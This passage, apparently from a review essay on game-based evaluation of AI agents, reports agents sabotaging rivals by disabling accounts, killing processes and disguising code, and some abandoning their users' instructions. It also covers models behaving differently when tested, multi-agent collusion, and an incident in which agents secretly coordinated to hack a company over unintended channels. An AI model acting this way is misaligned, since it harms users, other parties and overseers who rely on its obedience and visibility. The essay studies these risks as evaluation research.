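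With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or reached no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first locked the others out and later let them back in.

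Only one language could win, but a long fight hurt all three agents, so the situation was closer to the hawk-dove game than to a zero-sum chase. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented a new game to settle the conflict, a contest over which language ran fastest. The agent that favoured Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. An exact solution of the original game could not have predicted this, because the contest was not one of that game's legal moves.

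### Long histories

Agents don't need memory in a Markov game, but in the 50-agent run, earlier events strongly affected what the agents did later. They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, so they soon had to travel for wood. Of their 34 deaths, 22 came during the first night. An agent that died lost only the items it was carrying, but afterwards the agents huddled in shelters and attempted fewer risky tasks.

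Y Combinator sees this as growing caution, but hunger could also explain it. In the memo telling the others to stop distant scouting and wait in lit shelters, Ada gave a "hungry workforce" as the reason. A researcher could separate the two explanations by starting a new group with the same food and map but no record of the deaths.

The Gemini team faced a much longer chain of steps, each depending on the ones before. The agents had no assigned roles and together wrote 2,783 programs. They reached the dragon's world after 13 hours and 33 minutes and spent the other half of the run destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon and then killing it. A 20-turn chase does not test whether agents can keep to a plan through hundreds of setbacks. A longer chase would not either, because an evader that knows the sidestep rule can follow it forever without remembering anything.

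### Knowing that it is a test

A model that receives a board, a list of legal moves and a score can easily tell that it is playing a game. If it behaves differently in a test than in ordinary work, its moves are a poor guide to what it will do later. A researcher who sees only the moves also cannot tell a strong player that is holding back from a weak one. The results of Shi and colleagues are relevant because they show how much the set-up of a test can affect the kind of deception it finds, but they do not show whether the agents knew they were being tested.

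Researchers can use solved games to test whether the way a game is described affects how many mistakes a model makes. They could describe the same chase once as a board game and once as a guard following an intruder through a warehouse. The best moves would be identical, so any consistent difference in the number of mistakes would have to come from the description. The model might simply understand one description better, so the researchers would need several versions of each.

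### A chase between a task setter and a solver

Some researchers use the idea of a chase to train models on tasks that have no board. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) presents LURE, a method that trains language models to reason, using no tasks written by people. The evader is a model that chooses the difficulty of the next task, and an ordinary program generates a task of that difficulty. The pursuer is a pair of models, one that plans and one that carries out the plan, and it makes eight attempts to solve the task.

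If the pursuer solves the task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the evader's reward is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, minus a penalty for setting similar tasks too often. Before the penalty, the evader gets 0.5 for a task the pursuer solves in four of eight attempts, 0.25 for one it solves in six, and nothing for one it always or never solves. The pursuer gets 1 for each solution and a smaller reward for partial progress.

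The evader aims for half because the training learns by comparing attempts at the same task. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their results give it nothing to compare. The chance of getting a mixture is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

which is 99% when *p* is ½ but only 34% when *p* is 5%. An evader on a board does best if it is never caught, whereas this one wants to be caught half the time. Both players can gain at once, so the game is not zero-sum, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that it reaches an equilibrium.

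The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores in percent. R-Zero is an earlier method in which a model writes the problems and a filter discards those that are too easy or too hard.

| Benchmark | Before training | R-Zero | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomWiki (questions about family relationships) | 25.0 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 16.9 |
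| Average of nine other benchmarks | 34.1 | 34.1 | 34.7 |

The first three rows use the same kinds of task as the training. Removing the learned evader lowered the average over these three benchmarks from 48.0 to 37.4, a larger drop than any other change caused. The gains hardly carried over to other tasks. One extra correct answer among the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accounts for more than half of the 0.6-point gain in the last row. Yu and colleagues call the gains modest and dependent on the benchmark.

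The instructions for one of the roles had also leaked the answers to the logic puzzles. Removing the leak cut R-Zero's score on a sample of 300 puzzles from 68% to 6%.

LURE takes its training structure from pursuit games, with an opponent that keeps adjusting the difficulty. None of its models learned to chase anything on a board, so its results are not evidence that chasing skill transfers to reasoning.

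### Do game results predict behaviour in deployment?

Some researchers expect games to predict how agents will do in real work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that its puzzle games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and that real tasks involve all four. If that is right, a model that does badly on the games should also struggle with unfamiliar work.

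*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) credits games with some of Google DeepMind's biggest advances, including its work on protein structures. This claim is about learning methods, which can be useful for problems very different from the game where researchers developed them, even if no score in that game predicts what a deployed agent will do.

One argument against using these scores to predict how models will perform in products is that the scores change easily. On ARC-AGI-3, two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score and moved it ahead of Claude Opus 5, according to Code Newsletter. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would compare in a product with different settings.

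Test software can also record behaviour that the model never showed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) rechecked 1,855 interactions between seven models in four games and an auction. A limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This made the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid. The first version of the study had also used the wrong equilibrium for a bluffing game. It gave the ideal bluffing rate as 0.34, but the correct rate for the game as programmed was two thirds.

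In the valid data, the models bluffed at rates between 0.109 and 0.732, and a model's own rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. A game can therefore measure a stable habit, at least within that game. Evidence that habits carry over between games was weaker. The first version had reported a correlation between different kinds of strategic behaviour, but too little valid data remained to confirm it.

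Matches between GPT and Claude teams are also hard to interpret. In Bed Wars, with ten agents a side, the GPT team attacked more and the Claude team mostly defended. In Mindustry, with 50 a side, the GPT team won six of seven matches. If the teams were equally strong, one of them would still win at least six of seven about one time in eight. Some of the difference between the teams came from how the agents handled broken tools. When a fault prevented agents from breaking blocks in Bed Wars, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared a workaround, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. A difference in handling faults, like a navigation error, can be mistaken for a difference in strategy.

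Most published game results also come from agents that differ from deployed ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. But the studies it draws on for this mostly tested plain models, without the tools and added reasoning that deployed agents have.

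Single-agent tests can also miss risks that arise when agents interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report collusion-like behaviour that no agent's individual behaviour explains. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that most safety benchmarks still test one agent at a time. Their benchmark, GT-HarmBench, contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on game theory.

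Real incidents suggest which behaviours such tests should cover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, using channels that nobody had intended for communication. Nobody could have foreseen this from a game with one pursuer, one evader and no messages. The pricing experiment, in which sellers coordinated through a public list of prices, is much closer to this incident.

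To measure how well games predict deployment, a researcher would have to rank the same agents by their game results and by their conduct in real use, with the same tools and settings in both. This takes many agents, because with only seven, as in the audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.36 for 30 agents.
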